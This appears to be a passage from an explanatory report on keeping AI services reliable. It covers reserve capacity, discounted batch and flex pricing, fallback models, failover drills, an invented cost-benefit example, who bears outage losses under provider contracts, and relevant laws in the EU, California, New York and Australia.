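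Sorting changes into safe and risky groups fails when somebody labels a dangerous change safe, as CrowdStrike did with its detection rules and Cloudflare with its data files. Engineers could reduce such mistakes by sorting changes by what they can reach, so that any change that reaches every machine within minutes counts as risky, however ordinary its content. Software can assign the labels, which helps because an engineer in a hurry has a reason to call a change safe.

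The rollout speed is harder to choose for urgent security fixes, because a delay leaves users exposed but a rushed fix can break the service, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025. A canary release lasting a few minutes is a reasonable compromise, because it would catch at least the faults that cause immediate crashes.

### Selling idle capacity

A reserve costs less if somebody else pays to use it on ordinary days. AI providers do this by offering lower prices for work that can wait. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Pricing* listed these prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens for prompts of ordinary length:

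| Model and service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, batch or flex | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | $20 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Luna, standard | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, standard | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, batch | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Batch customers submit many requests together and accept a delay, which can be up to 24 hours at OpenAI. The provider can therefore run the work at night or whenever demand is low. Anthropic's *Introducing the Message Batches API* links the 50 percent discount to savings on infrastructure.

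OpenAI's *Flex processing* describes a service that is closer to a true reserve. Customers pay the batch price for slower answers, and OpenAI can refuse a request without charge when it lacks capacity. If a provider keeps 20 of its 100 machines in reserve and sells 70 percent of their time at half price, the reserve earns the same revenue as seven machines with all their time sold at full price.

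Customers may resubmit refused work, which weakens this approach. OpenAI suggests that they either wait longer before each new attempt or resend the request at the standard price. Customers who automate the second option turn interruptible work into ordinary work when capacity is short, so a provider that counts on reclaiming all 20 machines could recover far fewer. The provider can find out how many by occasionally refusing flex requests on a quiet day and measuring how much of the work returns.

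Selling idle time also doesn't protect against a fault that stops the whole fleet. A batch that has waited 23 hours is no longer easy to postpone.

### Falling back to a smaller model

During a shortage, a provider can answer some requests with a cheaper model instead of refusing them. Claude Haiku 5.5's price per token is a fortieth of Opus 5.5's, and GPT-6 Luna's is a hundredth of Astra's. Prices can differ from the provider's own costs, but gaps this large suggest that the small models need far less computing.

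If the earlier service, with four sites at 85 percent utilisation, loses one site, the provider could keep the other three at 90 percent by refusing 21 percent of requests. If the small model needs a fortieth of the computing per request, the provider could instead move about 21 percent of requests to that model and answer every request.

The small fallback model has to be loaded before the emergency, and the developer has to know which requests it can handle. Sorting emails is a good candidate, but on a long programming task the model may make mistakes that leave the user with more work than a refusal would have. Because the fallback shares much of the main model's infrastructure, it protects against a shortage much better than against a general outage. Users should know when they are getting the fallback, because otherwise it looks the same as silent degradation.

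### Keeping the old version partly running

A partial standby copy can require almost no extra machines. Suppose a fleet has 100 machines, and after a release 90 run the new version while 10 keep the old one and serve a tenth of users. If the new version fails, engineers can immediately move the most important customers to the old machines. They can then reload the old version onto the other 90, 10 every five minutes, which takes 45 minutes. A full standby copy could take over in seconds but would need 100 more machines.

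The users who stay on the old version also serve as a control group, which makes a small decline in quality easier to detect. But they wait longer for improvements, and the method doesn't help if the old version has a security hole or can't read data the new one has written.

Customers can also change models gradually. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises them to use a feature flag to move their traffic to a new version over a few hours. The stated purpose is to avoid a sudden rise in load, but a gradual move also gives customers time to notice worse answers.

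### Automating checks and practising failover

A short wait with automatic checks is as informative as a longer one with manual checks. Microsoft's monitors detected 74 percent of the 156 serious incidents before customers reported them. Responding took longer because engineers made every capacity increase and every urgent repair by hand. A quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend automating more of these decisions. That would reduce the need for spare machines, which are most useful to a team that can't add or move capacity quickly. However, automation can't detect problems it doesn't measure, and a faulty automatic response can spread faster than a person's mistake.

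How often a team practises failover determines how long a hidden fault in the backup can last. Suppose a working backup develops a hidden fault once every two years on average, and a drill always finds it. With one drill a year, the backup is broken about 21 percent of the time. Quarterly drills reduce this to 6 percent and monthly drills to 2 percent. A developer that already owns a second site may gain more protection from more frequent drills than from a third site.

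Each drill takes engineers' time and carries a small risk of causing an outage. Teams tend to hold drills during quiet hours to limit that risk, but a switch that works at 3 am may fail at the daily peak. Drills also cover only failures that someone has thought of.

### A worked decision

All figures in this example are invented. A developer is considering a reserve of machines that costs $3 million a year. It could sell the idle time for $1 million, so the net cost is $2 million. The reserve would prevent ordinary shortages that cost $0.8 million a year. It would also prevent 80 percent of the loss from a rare, very large outage. If that outage has a yearly probability p and causes a loss L, then:

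expected loss prevented = $0.8 million + 0.8 × p × L

The table shows this amount in millions of dollars a year. The reserve is worth buying when the figure is above 2.

| Yearly probability of the large outage | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $50 million | Loss of $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 3% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 20.8 |

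If an outage would lose the developer $50 million, the reserve is worth its cost when the probability of an outage is above 3 percent. That threshold would rise to 5.5 percent if the developer couldn't sell the idle time. If the loss would be $10 million, the reserve isn't worth its cost even if the outage happens once a decade.

Even after ten years without a large outage, the developer can't tell which row applies. If it thinks probabilities of 1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely, it should use the average, 5.5 percent, at which the reserve prevents an expected $3 million in losses a year. Uncertainty about the probability can therefore justify a reserve that wouldn't be worthwhile at 1 percent.

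The developer should also compare the reserve with cheaper measures. Suppose a limit on retries and monthly drills together cost $200,000 a year and halve the loss from the large outage. If that outage has a 3 percent chance of happening and would otherwise cost $50 million, these measures prevent an expected loss of $750,000. The reserve would then prevent only $1.4 million in losses a year, less than its $2 million cost. A team that evaluates each safeguard separately can therefore buy too many.

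An average is a poor guide if the loss would bankrupt the company. A firm with $100 million in cash might reasonably buy the reserve to avoid a 0.3 percent chance of losing $250 million, even though the benefit shown in the table is only $1.4 million.

### Who pays when the margin is too thin

The calculation above includes everybody's losses, but a developer may count only its own. Suppose it bears all of the loss from ordinary shortages and a fifth of the loss from the large outage, while its customers bear the rest. If the outage has a 10 percent probability and would cause a $50 million loss, the reserve prevents $4.8 million of losses a year, but only $1.6 million of those would fall on the developer, so the developer saves money by not buying the reserve.

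Contracts usually make the customer bear most of the loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is" and "as available". They exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic accepts no liability for suspending access, for example when the law forbids the service or a supplier withdraws something Anthropic needs. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

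Some contracts promise credits, which reduce the customer's bill after a failure. According to *Azure OpenAI SLA and Support*, by the consultancy Redress Compliance, Microsoft owes a credit of 10 percent of the month's charge for the affected service if availability falls below 99.9 percent. If a shop pays $10,000 a month for the service and loses $20,000 in sales for every hour without it, a four-hour outage costs it $80,000, and it receives a $1,000 credit. Redress Compliance adds that the agreement does not cover refusals at high load, a decline in the model's quality or the retirement of a model.

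Customers can pay for more reliable service. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises 99.9 percent availability for GPT-5.6 and older models, and the mode costs twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6 Astra has no speed guarantee in this mode, and only eligible enterprise contracts provide credits for missed speed targets. If a customer's traffic rises too quickly while the service is performing poorly, OpenAI may process some requests at the standard service level and charge the standard price.

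OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers reserved GPT-5.5 capacity at $750 a day for 50,000 input tokens a minute, with a 30-day minimum. At full use, this works out at $10.42 per million input tokens, compared with $12.50 in fast mode, so reserving is cheaper only above 83 percent utilisation (ignoring discounts for repeated text). A customer whose traffic peaks at 1.7 times its average, and who reserves enough for the peak, uses only 59 percent of the capacity and pays the equivalent of $17.70 per million. Like the developer, the customer must choose between paying for idle capacity and accepting some risk at busy times.

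Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a similar option, a Priority Tier that targets 99.5 percent uptime, but it is now available only to customers with existing commitments. The standard tier offers "best-effort availability".

There is a reasonable argument for these limits. A provider doesn't know whether a request comes from a student or a hospital, so if it had to cover every customer's losses, the student would pay higher prices to cover the hospital's. The hospital knows what it would lose in an outage and can arrange a backup. But the argument depends on customers being able to judge the risk, and they usually can't see how much spare capacity a provider has or which data centres it shares with rivals.

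People outside the contract have even less influence. If a hospital loses a patient's appointment during an outage, the patient has no claim to a service credit. If the patient sues the hospital, Anthropic's standard promise to defend its customers doesn't apply, because it covers only intellectual property claims. Victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help may never have heard of the model's developer. Lawsuits and reputational damage can still make the developer bear part of these losses, but usually long after it saved money on the safeguard.

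Competition can push developers to keep more slack or less. Buyers notice price and speed every day but notice a lack of slack only when the service fails, so a developer that pays for a large reserve may lose customers to one that doesn't. But Uptime Institute thinks that differences in reliability could become decisive for businesses choosing a provider, and that poor reliability may slow the use of AI in critical work. This pressure to be reliable works best for outages, which customers can count, and does little to make developers prepare for a rare disaster that no provider has had yet.

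### What the law requires

Rules could make developers take account of other people's losses, but the main ones leave companies largely free to decide how much slack to keep. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lists staged access as one of several example safeguards. A developer might start with vetted users and widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights at first. Companies that sign the code commit to appropriate safeguards, but they don't have to choose staged access.

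The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act imposes firmer duties, mainly on banks, insurers and other financial firms. Before a firm buys an IT service for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends heavily on that supplier or closely connected ones. It must weigh alternatives and prepare an exit plan, but it may still choose a single supplier. All but the smallest firms must also keep adequate redundant capacity and test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to the backup. In the invented example of hidden faults, a backup tested yearly would still be broken about a fifth of the time.

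California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a staged release, and an ordinary outage or a decline in coding quality would not normally count as a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety plans and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

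Australia's guidance for government agencies is more specific about rollout. *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms* covers gradual shifts of traffic, health checks before a system receives requests, and automatic rollback. But it lists these as things agencies "should" do, and sets no minimum canary size, soak period or spare capacity.

These laws are too new to provide good evidence about whether they reduce failures. Comparing reported incidents before and after the laws took effect could also mislead, because a duty to report will make incidents look more common even if nothing else changes.
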